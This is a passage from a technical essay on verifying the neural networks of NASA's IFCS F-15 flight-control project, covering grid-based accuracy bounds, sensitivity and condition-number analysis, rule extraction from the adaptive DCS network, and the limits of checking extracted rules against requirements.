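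Zakrzewski (2001) presented the grid method in *Verification of a trained neural network accuracy*. His work on fuel gauges was for Goodrich, so NASA does not appear to have paid for the original method. NASA did pay for a later stage, which it lists among its formal-methods contracts at Langley Research Center. Under that contract, Barron Associates and Goodrich were to develop ways of certifying non-adaptive networks for military and commercial aircraft. As part of this work, Hull, Ward and Zakrzewski (2002), in *Verification and validation of neural networks for safety-critical applications*, extended the limits to networks that use polynomials instead of tanh. They also reported that a software tool based on the methods was going through qualification by the Federal Aviation Administration.

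Researchers still use related methods. *Trustworthy AI in Numerics* (Haugen, Stepanenko and Hansen, 2025) estimates the overall size of a network and its slopes to certify networks that solve differential equations. Its algorithms reject any network that misses the required accuracy.

### Why the grid grows so fast

To limit the output everywhere, the method has to have a tested point close to every possible input. With *N* values along each of *n* inputs, the grid has *Nⁿ* points. The table below gives each input a range from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.1, and keeps *K* at 1.86 throughout:

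| Inputs | Grid points | Corners per cell | Uncertainty by the simple method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,681 | 4 | ±0.16 |
| 3 | 68,921 | 8 | ±0.21 |
| 4 | 2.8 million | 16 | ±0.25 |
| 5 | 116 million | 32 | ±0.28 |
| 8 | 8 trillion | 256 | ±0.37 |

The uncertainty also grows with the number of inputs, because the corners of a cell lie further apart, so a network with more inputs needs a finer grid to reach the same precision. At a million evaluations a second, evaluating the grid takes about two minutes for five inputs and three months for eight. Splitting the pre-trained network into sub-networks with at most five inputs therefore made it a much better candidate for this method than a single network with all eight. Even so, the largest training sets in the specification had about 100,000 records, which is only enough for a five-input grid with ten values per input.

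The same growth affects testing around a single flight condition. The specification calls for varying all eight inputs at two conditions, Mach 0.64 at 16,000 feet and Mach 1.35 at 34,000 feet. For example, engineers were to move the angle of attack up to 2 degrees either way in quarter-degree steps, and the altitude up to 500 feet in steps of 125. Varying one input at a time takes 120 tests per condition, while testing every combination would take 3.7 billion.

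Zakrzewski (2004), in *Randomized approach to verification of neural networks*, accepted that exponential growth limits the grid method to problems with few inputs and proposed random testing instead. The number of random tests needed does not depend on the number of inputs, and he found that it drops sharply if no test fails. About 3 million tests without a failure are enough to show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one input in a million gives an unacceptable error, whereas a general-purpose statistical bound would require nearly 2 trillion tests. However, the result is a probability. The tests can miss a steep band so narrow that random inputs almost never land in it, and the aircraft may still fly through that band. Zakrzewski left open whether certification authorities would accept statistical evidence.

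### Where there is no slope to measure

A Lipschitz constant exists only if the output never jumps. The tanh formula has no jumps, but the software around the pre-trained network does.

The specification limits the network's angle-of-attack input to 20 degrees if the Mach number is at most 0.85 or the altitude is at least 25,000 feet, and to 14 degrees otherwise. For an aircraft at 20,000 feet with an angle of attack of 18 degrees, the input drops from 18 to 14 degrees when the speed rises from Mach 0.85 to 0.851. The network is smooth, but this drop makes its output to the controller jump. Applying the slope formula to the network alone would miss the jump, so the analysis has to include the pre-processing code.

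The DCS's output can jump at any boundary between cells. In the guide's simplified description, the network finds the node nearest to the input and outputs that node. If this were the whole calculation, the sensitivity would be exactly zero inside every cell, and slopes sampled there would miss the jumps. At the boundary between a cell with a stored output of 0.2 and one with 0.5, the output would change by 0.3. Dividing that change by a step of 0.02 across the boundary gives a "sensitivity" of 15, and a step of 0.002 gives 150. The figure grows without limit as the step shrinks, so its size depends on the step the reviewer chooses.

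Blending the stored outputs of neighbouring cells, as in Bruske and Sommer's design, makes the jumps smaller but does not remove them. The earlier example had centroids A (1, 1), B (4, 2) and C (2, 5), with stored outputs of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2. If B is linked to both A and C, but A and C are not linked to each other, the averaging formula still produces a jump at (2.5, 1.5), midway between A and B. Just on A's side, the network averages the outputs of A and B and returns 0.350. Just on B's side, it also includes C and returns 0.333, so a tiny change in the input lowers the output by about 5 percent.

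At the boundaries between cells, the useful measurement is the height of the jump in the output. The exact rules locate each boundary, and engineers can calculate the height by evaluating the formulas on both sides at points along it. A network with 19 cells has up to 171 boundaries, and the height can vary along each one. Mackall and colleagues advise examining the whole boundary of a DCS region, not just its corners and midpoints. Inside each cell the blended formula is smooth, so ordinary sensitivity analysis works there.

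### Sensitivity to the weights

Calculating how the output responds to a weight works in the same way. For the one-layer network,

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial v_j} = \tanh u_j, \qquad \frac{\partial y}{\partial w_{ji}} = v_j\,(1 - \tanh^2 u_j)\,x_i$$

The toy network at the start, whose only input is the Mach number, can serve as a check on the formula. Raising its weight of 1.5 to 1.6 changed the output at Mach 0.5 by 0.095, close to the 0.094 that the formula predicts.

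In the two-input example at (2, 0), the output's sensitivities are 0.92 and 0.54 to the output weights 1.2 and −0.7, and 0.36 and −1.00 to the weights 0.8 and 0.3 on *x*₁. The weights on *x*₂ have no effect there because *x*₂ is 0. At (0, 0) the output is 0 whatever the values of the six weights, so a test at that point would pass even if every weight were wrong. The guide requires engineers who reuse an old network to confirm that its weights have not changed in loading. They can compare the stored numbers directly, but if they rely on test inputs, they need points at which every weight has a noticeable effect.

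Sensitivity to the weights also determines how training behaves, because a training program adjusts each weight according to its effect on the error. Much of Schumann's appendix covers how this can go wrong.

### Scaling, condition numbers and rounding

Differences in scale among the inputs can distort the cells of a DCS, and they also cause problems in training. Schumann recommends scaling the inputs to a common range, such as 0 to 1, before training. A reader must then undo the scaling to interpret a sensitivity in the original units. If altitudes of 5,000 to 50,000 feet are scaled to 0 to 1, a sensitivity of 0.9 in scaled units is 0.00002 per foot.

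Small outputs can make training appear successful when it isn't. Schumann trained a network on IFCS data with the software's default settings, which stopped training when the sum of the squared errors fell below 0.001. The software stopped after only 100 iterations and reported success, although the network had not learned the function. The outputs were so small that the error was below the threshold almost from the start. In the guide's sample data, the largest of the 15 outputs is 0.0073, and a network that always returned zero would meet the threshold with a total squared error of 0.0002.

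Scaling problems can arise even with a function as simple as *y* = *x*. Schumann tried to train a network with one tanh unit, *y* = *v* tanh(*wx*), to reproduce it over a small and a large range of inputs. Tanh is nearly linear only close to zero, so *w* must be tiny and *v* must be large to compensate. To keep the error within 0.001, *w* has to be about 0.055 and *v* about 18 for inputs up to 1, and about 0.0000017 and 577,000 for inputs up to 1,000. Schumann found that training on the large range was extremely slow and might not finish.

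The condition number can warn of such trouble. Near its minimum, the training error forms a bowl whose curvature depends on the direction in which the weights change. The condition number is the largest curvature divided by the smallest, calculated as the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of the error's second derivatives. When it is near 1, the bowl is round and any reasonable method finds the bottom quickly, but when it is large, the bowl is a long, narrow valley and training can be slow.

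Suppose the error is 100*a*² + *b*², where *a* and *b* are the distances of two weights from their best values. The condition number is 100. Gradient descent, the simplest training method, moves each weight downhill by a fixed rate times the slope, and no single rate works well for both weights here. At a rate of 0.015, *a* doubles in size at every step and training diverges. At 0.009, training converges, but *b* shrinks by only 1.8 percent per step and takes about 250 steps to fall to a hundredth of its starting value.

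For the one-unit network with inputs up to 1, the output is about 330 times as sensitive to *w* as to *v*, so the condition number is at least 100,000. For inputs up to 1,000, it exceeds 10²³, which is too large for double-precision arithmetic, with its roughly 16 digits. Dividing the inputs and outputs by 1,000 lowers the condition number to about 10¹¹. The remaining difficulty comes from the required accuracy, which is one part in a million after scaling.

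The pre-trained network's training method, Levenberg–Marquardt, handles poor conditioning better than gradient descent because it takes curvature into account, but no method is immune. Schumann ran three search methods on Rosenbrock's function, a standard test with a curved valley and a condition number of about 2,500 at its minimum. One method reached the minimum, one stalled far away from it, and one diverged. He therefore advises engineers to check whether training stopped because the program found a minimum or because it got stuck.

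A large condition number suggests that training may have stopped too early and that the data barely determine some combinations of weights, so retraining could produce quite different ones. A network with a large condition number can still match the wind-tunnel data well, and errors on test data are better evidence of its accuracy. Calculating the condition number takes a lot of computation because the Hessian has a row and a column for every weight. Schumann describes estimates that need less computation, but they give only lower limits, so a low estimate does not rule out a large condition number.

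Rounding also limits how accurately engineers can measure sensitivity. The guide's design section describes sensitivity as a ratio of small changes, which encourages engineers to make the changes as small as possible. In single precision, the example network's output at (2, 0), about 0.73, can be off by 0.00000003. If *x*₁ changes by 0.000001, rounding alone can shift the measured sensitivity by 0.06, while the true value is −0.005. The formula avoids subtracting two rounded outputs, but it still depends on the computer's version of tanh, and the specification calls for a "digital approximation" of that function. Schumann had recently found that a small embedded computer, a Lego brick, calculated exponentials badly from a series. A series that stops at the tenth power, for example, gives 12,842 for e¹⁰ instead of 22,026.

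### Tracking the weights in flight

The guide concentrates on the pre-trained network and leaves most questions about online learning to later research. NASA researchers at Ames and Dryden did much of that work. In *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues aimed to provide rigorous methods for certifying learning systems, and Gupta, Guenther and colleagues reported simulation results from the F-15 project. Between 2003 and 2007, Schumann, Pramod Gupta and Yan Liu, whose validity index marked regions with too little data, also developed measures of how much each weight influences the output and how far engineers can trust it. They covered the DCS and the sigma-pi network, another online learning network, which multiplies inputs together before weighting them.

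The usual way to turn weight sensitivities into a margin of error treats each weight as uncertain, with a typical error *σ<sub>k</sub>*. If the errors are independent, the resulting uncertainty in the output is

$$\sigma_y = \sqrt{\sum_k \left(\frac{\partial y}{\partial w_k}\right)^2 \sigma_k^2}$$

Sensitivity is easy to calculate for a sigma-pi network, because the output is a weighted sum of products. Take *y* = *w*₁ + *w*₂*x*₁ + *w*₃*x*₂ + *w*₄*x*₁*x*₂. When *x*₁ = 2 and *x*₂ = 3, the sensitivities to the four weights are 1, 2, 3 and 6. If each weight is uncertain by 0.01, the output is uncertain by 0.01 × √50, or about 0.07. When both inputs are 0, the output is uncertain by only 0.01. The uncertainty therefore has to be recalculated as the aircraft moves, which a monitor can do while the network learns.

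Unlike Zakrzewski's limits, such a margin is not a guarantee, because it depends on how well the monitor has estimated the uncertainty of the weights. For a DCS, the margin can also fail abruptly when a centroid moves, because an input near a cell boundary may then fall into a different cell. The output jumps, even though its calculated sensitivity to the centroid's position may have been close to zero just before. Changing the stored outputs doesn't cause such jumps. With the averaging formula, raising A's stored output by 0.1 raises the network's output at A's centroid by 0.087.

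## Checking the rules and sensitivities against requirements

A rule or a sensitivity becomes evidence when a reviewer compares it with a requirement. Mackall and colleagues include sample requirements for the pre-trained network at the back of their guide. The network had flown as Class B software, the category for experimental vehicles, and they note that the sample covers only some of what Class A, the category for crewed vehicles, would require.

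### The sample requirements

Several of the requirements can be checked without analyzing the network. The program must fit into 512 KB of permanent memory and 256 KB of working memory, and it must run about 40 times a second on a Motorola 88000 processor. An engineer can measure both memory use and speed. Each input limit is just as easy to trace, because it is a line of code like the one for sideslip.

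Finding the line does not show that the limit is sensible. The software replaces any altitude below 5,000 feet with 5,000, so the network never receives a true low altitude. Schumann's appendix warns that even a range starting at zero could be dangerous for an aircraft that has to operate in Death Valley, which lies below sea level.

The accuracy requirement appears in two versions. The first limits the largest error to about 15 percent of the variable's range and the root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error) to about 5 percent of it. The second limits the largest error to 15 percent and the average error to 5 percent, without specifying what the percentages refer to. Nine errors of 3 percent and one of 15 percent have an average of 4.2 percent but a root mean square of 5.5 percent, so a network with these errors could pass the second version and fail the first.

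The choice of reference quantity for the 15 percent tolerance matters more. Suppose a derivative ranges from −0.02 to −0.001 across the flight envelope. If the tolerance is 15 percent of that range, or 0.00285, the network could return +0.00185 where the correct value is −0.001 and still meet the requirement. The controller would then act as if a control surface pushed the aircraft in the opposite direction. If the tolerance is 15 percent of the derivative's own value, the output must lie between −0.00115 and −0.00085, so its sign is correct.

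Other requirements set no measurable limits. The outputs must be "accurate enough to ensure vehicle stability", the training error must be "appropriate for the derivative range", and the flying qualities must be "acceptable". A reviewer could put numbers on the first requirement using a study described in the same document, in which engineers raised three of the main derivatives by 100 percent and lowered them by 50 percent. For example, if the stabilator derivative is −0.01 and the aircraft flies acceptably with −0.02 and with −0.005, "accurate enough" could become "between −0.02 and −0.005". But the study covered only three of the 26 derivatives.

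Some sub-networks had large errors or grew too big, so the engineers shrank the flight envelope to avoid the troublesome regions. According to the document, no data exist on which networks have the smaller envelope, so a reviewer who found a large error at a high angle of attack could not tell whether it was a defect or a permitted exception. Many requirements also have empty brackets after the word "shall", presumably meant for the identifying number needed for requirements tracing.

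### Testing a range, a slope and a sign

The two-input network from the sensitivity discussion, *y* = 1.2 tanh(0.8*x*₁ − 0.5*x*₂) − 0.7 tanh(0.3*x*₁ + *x*₂), shows what a reviewer can prove about a pre-trained network.

Suppose the output must stay between −2 and 2 whenever both inputs lie between −2 and 2. For these inputs, both sums inside the tanh functions stay between −2.6 and 2.6, and tanh 2.6 is 0.989. The output's magnitude is therefore at most (1.2 + 0.7) × 0.989, or 1.88, so the requirement holds for every input in the square. The true maximum is about 1.81. Testing the network on a grid of points would prove this only if combined with a bound on the slope, as in Zakrzewski's method.

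Mackall and colleagues describe an easier way to meet a range requirement, which is to clip the network's output as well as its inputs. One traceable line of code then guarantees the range, but the value may still be wrong. If the range is −0.02 to −0.005 and the network returns +0.3 when the correct value is −0.018, the controller receives −0.005, less than a third of the correct magnitude. They therefore advise testers to examine the clipped points and the region around them.

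For smoothness, the guide tells engineers to check that there are "no unexpected jumps", but it gives no figure. A usable requirement would need one. For the example network, it could be an output change of at most 0.1 for an error of 0.1 in *x*₁, which the sensitivity limits already guarantee. Schumann also outlines an adaptive sensitivity analysis, which covers the envelope with test points and needs fewer of them where the sensitivity is low. He writes that this can guarantee correct behaviour around each point, provided that the network's function has no abrupt changes. A smoothness check is supposed to establish that condition. Engineers can replace the assumption with a calculated limit on how fast the slope can change, such as the 1.32 for the example network.

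The sample set has no requirement about the sign of a response, although the controller depends on several such signs. A requirement that a derivative be negative everywhere is a range requirement with a limit of zero. To check that the output falls as an input rises, the reviewer needs the sign of a sensitivity. In the example, the sensitivity to *x*₂ is −0.6*s*₁ − 0.7*s*₂. Because *s*₁ and *s*₂ are always positive, the output falls as *x*₂ rises at every possible input. A requirement that the output rise with *x*₁ fails because the sensitivity to *x*₁ is −0.21 at (4, −1.2).

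A box rule cannot show whether the network meets a requirement that its output change in a particular direction. The rule gives only a range for the whole cell, and the output may rise, fall or do both inside it.

### The 2004 comparison with the project's documents

Darrah and colleagues compared the rules extracted from the DCS against two IFCS documents, the Software and Interface Requirements Specification and the Interface Control Document. They describe four checks and what each might uncover, but don't report any defects found. They don't print the permitted ranges, so a reader cannot repeat the comparison. The last column below applies the checks to the three rules they print, using the pre-trained network's input limits in place of the permitted ranges and assuming angles are in degrees.

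| Check | Finding that would need an explanation | The three printed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Input ranges | A rule admits inputs outside the permitted range | Mach number, altitude and angle of attack are well inside; sideslip includes negative values |
| Zero crossings | A range for Mach number or altitude includes zero | The lowest values are Mach 0.739 and 19,206 feet |
| Smooth transitions | Neighbouring cells have very different output ranges | The ranges for $C_{m_\alpha}$ overlap between cells 1 and 2, and are 0.0006 apart between cells 2 and 3 |
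| Ranges after a failure | Learning after a failure creates cells outside the expected range | No rules from a failure case |

A reviewer needs the interface document to interpret the sideslip entry. The pre-trained network's requirements call for the absolute value of the sideslip angle, so that network treats 3 degrees to the left and 3 degrees to the right alike. All three DCS rules have a negative lower limit for sideslip, which would violate the pre-trained network's specification. The negative limits may equally be correct, because the two directions differ after damage to one wing, and the DCS would need the sign to learn the difference.

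Darrah and colleagues' main example of a possible defect is a poor choice of starting values for the centroids. They write that if the first two centroids start with all their values at zero, the cells might come to include values outside the flight envelope, and the reviewer would see this in the rules' antecedents. With box rules, the reviewer could easily miss it. Suppose that all the data lie near 20,000 feet and that the learning rates are 0.1 for the nearest centroid and 0.01 for its linked neighbour, as in the earlier example. After 100 inputs, before the network adds any cells, the nearest centroid has reached 20,000 feet and the neighbour only about 12,700. The neighbour's cell includes everything below about 16,300 feet, so an aircraft that descended to 15,000 feet would enter it. But no data point is nearest to the neighbour, so the algorithm writes no rule for it. Exact rules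 would show the cell, but with box rules the reviewer's only clue would be that the network has more centroids than rules.

The zero-crossing check works better. If a sensor dropped out and left one record with an altitude of zero in the training data, the box for the cell that received that record would stretch down to zero, and a reviewer would notice at once. The check would then have caught a fault in the data, which the network may or may not have learned from.

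The smoothness check is weaker than the close fit in the table suggests. The rule for cell 1 allows any value of $C_{m_\alpha}$ from 0.346 to 0.409, and the rule for cell 2 allows 0.406 to 0.478. A jump from 0.346 to 0.478 at the boundary, an increase of more than a third, would satisfy both rules. Because the ranges come from the training targets, the close fit between them shows mainly that the simulator's data changed gradually along the flight path. Darrah and colleagues give no figure for how smooth a transition has to be.

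An input range that widens after a failure isn't necessarily a defect. The IFCS was meant to simulate failures and let the network adapt to them, and the researchers expected some failures to push learning beyond the normal ranges. They propose that a rule outside those ranges should direct engineers to a region that needs more simulation. They also suggest checking whether the network keeps what it learned before the failure, which a reviewer could do by comparing rules extracted before and after.

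They acknowledge that a research project may not have well-defined requirements, and that adaptive networks make requirements even harder to write. They suggest that someone who understands the general goal can read the rules and judge whether the network meets it. This is expert judgement rather than verification, because two experts may disagree and neither can cite a written requirement that the network violates. Reading the rules could still lead to better requirements, since an engineer who saw the range 0.346 to 0.409 written out might be able to say what the limits should be.

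### Handing the rules to a model checker

Darrah and colleagues also suggested that formal methods, such as a model checker, could validate the rules. Taylor and Darrah built on the same idea in a 2005 paper that classed rule extraction as a formal method. A model checker is a program that takes a description of a system, given as a set of states and the possible steps between them, and a property written in logic. It explores every state the system can reach, then either confirms the property or returns a sequence of steps that breaks it.

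Extracted rules could serve as the description:

1. Each rule becomes a state, in which the aircraft is somewhere in that cell and the outputs are somewhere in the rule's ranges.
2. Engineers add the possible steps from each cell to its neighbours.
3. They write a requirement as a property, such as "$C_{m_\alpha}$ always lies between 0.2 and 0.5".
4. The model checker searches for a violation.

The three printed rules meet that requirement, since their ranges run from 0.274 to 0.478. Comparing two columns of numbers is enough to see this without a model checker. A model checker is more useful for properties of sequences, such as whether $C_{m_\alpha}$ never changes by more than 0.15 when the aircraft passes from one cell to the next. It would report a violation for the step from cell 2 to cell 3, where the value drops from 0.478 to 0.274. The network probably never makes that jump, but the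 rules don't exclude it, so an engineer would have to go back to the network to find out. The steps between cells would also have to come from a model of how the aircraft flies, which the rules do not contain.

Darrah and colleagues do not report running a model checker, and no results from one on the flight rules seem to have reached print.

### When a proof about the rules covers the network

Even a successful run would have proved something about the rules. Suppose a requirement says that for every input in a region *Q* the output must lie in a range *S*, and that rule *i* consists of a box *B<sub>i</sub>* and an output range *I<sub>i</sub>*. A proof from the rules covers the network *N* if three conditions hold:

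- every input in *Q* lies in at least one box
- for every input *x* in a box *B<sub>i</sub>*, the network's output *N*(*x*) lies in *I<sub>i</sub>*
- for every box that reaches into *Q*, the range *I<sub>i</sub>* lies within *S*

A program can check the first and third conditions from the rules alone. The second depends on the network.

The DCS box rules fail the second condition in the three-centroid example. The network returns 0.344 at A's centroid, but the rule for that cell allows at most 0.232. The rule would therefore meet a requirement that the output be at most 0.25, even though the network violates it.

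The first condition is also hard to meet. For example, a requirement might cover Mach 0.74 to 0.80 and 19,500 to 21,000 feet, with the angle of attack between 1 and 3 degrees and the sideslip within 1 degree of zero. The three printed boxes cover 42 percent of that region in Mach number and altitude alone, but only 1.3 percent when the two angles are included. The rules that Darrah and colleagues left out would add to this coverage, but boxes that follow a flight path so tightly are unlikely to fill the space around it.

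A proof about the rules may not hold for the network even when the rules have high fidelity. If *Q* takes up 1 percent of the input space, rules that agree with the network on 99 percent of inputs could disagree with it everywhere in *Q*. A proof about exact rules that include the blending formula does hold for the network, but only because those rules repeat the network's own calculation.

Darrah and colleagues do not claim that rules amount to a proof. Their stated aim was to find out whether rules could help "along with other techniques", and they write that at a minimum the rules would give some confidence that the network behaves as intended. This is reasonable when a rule looks wrong, because the reviewer can run the network on an input from that cell and check whether the fault is real. Even an unfaithful rule can lead to a real defect this way. The same is not true when every rule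 looks right, because the reviewer has no particular input to try. Confidence drawn from a clean set of box rules would rest on the data that went into them.

### How hard it is to check the rules themselves

A program could in principle test the second condition, that the rules hold of the network. Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, worked out how difficult that is, along with two related problems. His main results concern networks of ReLU units, which pass on their sum if it is positive and otherwise return 0, and he extends several of them to networks that use only 0 and 1. He treats three properties of a set of rules:

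- it holds if the network obeys every rule for every input
- it is consistent if at least one network could obey all the rules
- it is exhaustive if the rules never leave more than one permitted output for an input

Checking whether rules hold is co-NP-complete. A computer can quickly confirm a counterexample to a wrong rule, but every known method for finding one, or proving that none exists, can take work that grows exponentially with the size of the network. This applies to box rules, rules with weighted sums, M-of-N rules and monotonicity rules, which require an output to rise or fall with certain inputs.

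Wurm's proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. Solving the puzzle means finding true or false values that satisfy a list of clauses, such as "*a* or *b*" and "not *a* or *b*". The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each letter, and its output can reach 1 exactly when the puzzle has a solution. So the rule "if all inputs lie between 0 and 1, the output is below 1" holds only when there is no solution. For the two clauses above, setting *a* to 0 and *b* to 1 gives an output of 1, so the rule fails. For the clauses "*a*" and "not *a*", no input gives 1, so the rule holds. A fast way to check every such rule would also solve every such puzzle quickly, which computer scientists doubt is possible.

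The hard part of the same proof is handling the possible on-off patterns of the ReLU units. Once a pattern is fixed, only linear conditions remain, and a program can solve those fast. In the worst case, the program must check every pattern, which means 1,024 patterns for 10 units and about 10¹⁵ for 50. Many of these patterns may never occur in a given network.

Checking consistency and exhaustiveness is at least as hard for box rules, weighted-sum rules and M-of-N rules. Both are easy to check for a set made up only of monotonicity rules. Such a set is always consistent, because a network with a constant output obeys every rule in it, and never exhaustive, because the output could be any of many constants.

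These results do not make the DCS rules hard to check, because Wurm's proof relies on box rules that can join ranges with "or" as well as "and", whereas an extracted DCS rule is a single box. Two such rules contradict each other only if their boxes overlap and their output ranges do not. With 19 cells, a program has to compare 171 pairs of rules. The three printed flight rules don't overlap, so they are consistent. Some network could therefore satisfy all three, but the DCS might not. If a DCS only returns the category of the nearest centroid, checking a rule against it is also easy. For each cell whose category differs from the rule's, linear programming determines whether the cell extends into the rule's box. This method does not work for the flight networks, which output blended numbers, because the conditions are no longer linear.

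Wurm also proved a limit on what rules can express. If a finite set of box, weighted-sum or M-of-N rules is both consistent and exhaustive for ReLU networks, the only network it can describe has a constant output. For example, a network that returns its input, *y* = *x*, between 0 and 1 satisfies ten rules of the form "if *x* is between 0.3 and 0.4, then *y* is between 0.3 and 0.4". So does a network whose output differs from *x* by a few hundredths in the middle of each interval. A hundred narrower rules would allow only smaller differences, but could not eliminate them. An exact rule for the DCS avoids this limit only if its conclusion is a formula that links the output to the input, which Wurm's definition of a rule does not include.

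He writes that he knew of no earlier attempt to verify extracted rules, but Thrun had used validity interval analysis to prove rules about trained networks decades before. However, nobody appears to have published such a check for rules from the DCS.

### Snapshots and constrained learning

According to Mackall and colleagues, the DCS learns in blocks, taking in several data samples at once and running a number of learning iterations on them. Each block changes the network, so rules extracted beforehand describe an earlier version of it. *Monitoring techniques for an online neuro-adaptive controller* cites earlier work with formal methods that found that the learning data significantly affects how certain kinds of network behave.

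A proof can remain valid through some further learning if it leaves a margin. With the averaging formula, if no stored output changes by more than 0.001 in an update, and the centroids and links do not change, the network's output cannot change by more than 0.001. A proof that the output is at least 0.05 inside its limit then remains valid for 50 updates. This argument fails once a centroid moves or a link disappears, because the output may jump.

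Darrah and colleagues proposed repeating the extraction to follow how the network develops. A book chapter, *Rule Extraction to Understand Changes in an Adaptive System*, describes the aim of turning the technique into a software tool to verify networks and monitor their state. After a flight, engineers could use a series of rule sets to see when a cell appeared or its range shifted. During a flight nobody has time to read the rules, so a program would have to compare each new set with numerical limits. That program could compare the network's actual output with the same limits without needing the rules.

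Zeshan Kurd and Tim Kelly at the University of York approached the problem from the design of the network. Kurd and Kelly, in *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*, start from the safety case, a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. They argue that the lack of one had kept neural networks in advisory roles, and they set out four criteria that a network should meet:

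- It performs the intended function, or a part of that function for which engineers have found and dealt with all the hazards.
- Its behaviour is predictable and repeatable, and learning does not spoil what it already does correctly.
- It tolerates faulty inputs.
- It produces no hazardous outputs.

They consider sensitivity analysis insufficient for the first criterion because it treats the network as a black box. This objection applies to tests that change an input slightly and observe the output, but not to limits calculated from the weights, which use the network's internal structure and hold for every input in a region. For the third criterion, they define a fault as an input outside the specified set. The pre-trained network handles such inputs by clipping, but a broken altitude sensor that reads a steady 20,000 feet would not count as a fault because that value is within the set.

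The DCS violates the second criterion by design. In the earlier example, one learning step moved the point (2.7, 1) from cell B to cell A, whether or not its previous output was correct. Kurd and Kelly suggest constraints on learning that engineers would derive from a hazard analysis. In the strictest version, the network may learn during development but not in service.

Milder constraints could suit a DCS. If the software fixed the centroids and links at takeoff, the exact rules for the cell boundaries would stay valid for the whole flight, and only the stored outputs would change. If it also refused to store outputs outside a permitted range, the averaging formula would always return a value within that range, however long the network learned. Bruske and Sommer's original sum would not guarantee this. A reviewer could trace the range requirement to the line of code that enforces it.

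Kurd and Kelly do not describe how to construct a network from rules, though they cite earlier work that developed fuzzy networks by refining partial specifications. Elsarrar comes closer to constructing a network from rules by placing the first centroids in the middle of an expert's box rules. But ordinary DCS learning then moves the centroids, so without constraints the expert's rules would become outdated as quickly as extracted ones.

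Constraints reduce performance, as Kurd and Kelly acknowledge. A 50 percent limit on the correction to $C_{m_\alpha}$ would have been easy to verify, but it would have stopped the network from learning the larger shift seen in the 2003 flights.

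## How rule sets grow with the size of the network

A reviewer can use a set of rules only if it is short enough to read. The set of box rules for the DCS was short enough because the algorithm produces one rule per cell, and the IFCS networks had few cells. The pre-trained network, whose units each affect the output across the whole input space, would have needed far more rules. The number of rules depends mostly on the number of inputs, the precision the reviewer needs and the form of the rules, and less on the number of weights.

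### How large the IFCS networks were

In the simulated run that ended with 19 cells, the DCS had 68 links between them. Hageman and colleagues then trained it on data from a flight in early 2003, ending with 22 cells and 70 links. Both runs tested the correction to $C_{m_\alpha}$, which belongs to the pitching-moment network, one of the five. If the other four networks were of similar size, the whole system would have had about 100 box rules, which a reviewer could read in an afternoon.

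If each link marks one boundary between two cells, the exact rules need roughly 136 of a possible 342 conditions for the 19-cell network and 140 of 462 for the 22-cell network. The true numbers are probably higher, because neighbouring cells with no data between them have no link.

These networks were small partly by design. The first version of the DCS stored the corrections to all 26 derivatives in one very large network, which trained slowly and let the data for one axis disturb another. A separate network for each derivative would have taken too much computation, so the engineers grouped the derivatives by axis. They could also use a configuration file to set how large an error had to be before the network added a cell. A lower threshold would have produced more cells and therefore more rules.

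The size of the pre-trained network is harder to establish. The sample requirements that Mackall and colleagues print call for one hidden layer and possibly a second, but don't specify the number of units. They do give the program 512 KB of permanent memory, which holds at most 131,072 four-byte numbers. Divided among 34 sub-networks, one for each set of training data, that is about 3,900 numbers each, even if the memory held nothing else.

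The guide's rule of thumb, 100 training examples per weight, suggests smaller networks. The training sets had between about 500 and 100,000 records, enough for 5 to 1,000 weights. A sub-network with five inputs and one hidden layer of *h* units has 7*h* + 1 weights and constant terms, so a limit of 1,000 allows up to 142 hidden units.

The engineers had other reasons to keep the networks small. The guide advises training until a network reaches the smallest error with the fewest weights, since a network with too many weights may do poorly on new data. *An Examination of Aircraft Aerodynamic Estimation Using Neural Networks* (1995), a study for the same F-15, looked for ways to reach the required accuracy while minimising network size. One of its accuracy limits was ±3.77 percent, much stricter than the 15 percent in the later requirements.

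Researchers had already extracted rules from networks of this size. The largest early extraction described so far was for the telephone problem in Craven's experiments, where the networks had 10,839 weights in all, but they only sorted inputs into classes.

### Combinations for a single unit

Methods that read the weights have to search through 3ⁿ possible rules at each unit with *n* true-or-false inputs. The signs of the weights shorten the search, because an input with a positive weight helps switch the unit on only when it is true. The program then only has to decide whether to include each input, which leaves 2ⁿ combinations.

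The last column of the table shows how many rules the search would have to return for a unit that switches on when at least half of its inputs are true:

| Inputs | Possible rules (3ⁿ) | After using the signs (2ⁿ) | Rules needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 243 | 32 | 10 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 1,024 | 252 |
| 20 | 3.5 billion | 1.05 million | 184,756 |
| 40 | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 1.1 × 10¹² | 1.4 × 10¹¹ |
| 228 | 6 × 10¹⁰⁸ | 4 × 10⁶⁸ | 2 × 10⁶⁷ |

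The network in the bottom row has as many inputs as the DNA promoter network mentioned earlier. Even a perfect search would be useless at that size, because nobody could store the resulting rules, let alone read them.

A single M-of-N rule replaces the whole last column, and finding it can also be fast. Alexander and Mozer report that for rules that join their conditions only with "and" or only with "or", the search work grows in proportion to the number of inputs, so a unit with 228 inputs takes about 11 times as much work as a unit with 20.

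Rule sets grow large again when a program combines the rules of several layers. Dancey and colleagues point out that M-of-N rules stay concise only if the conditions in each rule are interchangeable, and that standard training does not tend to make them interchangeable.

Extraction can still give short rules when the underlying pattern is simple. *NeuroRule* (2017), an online copy of a 1995 paper about finding patterns in large databases, reports rules similar to, or more concise than, those from symbolic methods such as decision trees.

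### Boxes for a smooth output

The pre-trained network's inputs are continuous and its output is a number, so the natural kind of rule gives a range of outputs for a box of inputs. Dividing each of *d* inputs into *k* intervals gives *k<sup>d</sup>* boxes. Choosing the boxes more cleverly often reduces their number, but there is a very simple function for which it doesn't help.

Take the average of *d* inputs, each between 0 and 1. A single unit can compute it. Suppose the range in each conclusion may be at most a tenth as wide as the output's full range. Inside a box, the average varies by the mean of the box's side lengths, so that mean can be at most 0.1. Among boxes with the same mean side length, the one with equal sides has the largest volume. No box can therefore fill more than 0.1<sup>*d*</sup> of the space, and the rules need at least 10<sup>*d*</sup> boxes however anyone arranges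 them:

| Inputs | Boxes for ranges a tenth as wide as the output's | Boxes for ranges a twentieth as wide |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 160,000 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 3.2 million |
| 8 | 100 million | 25.6 billion |

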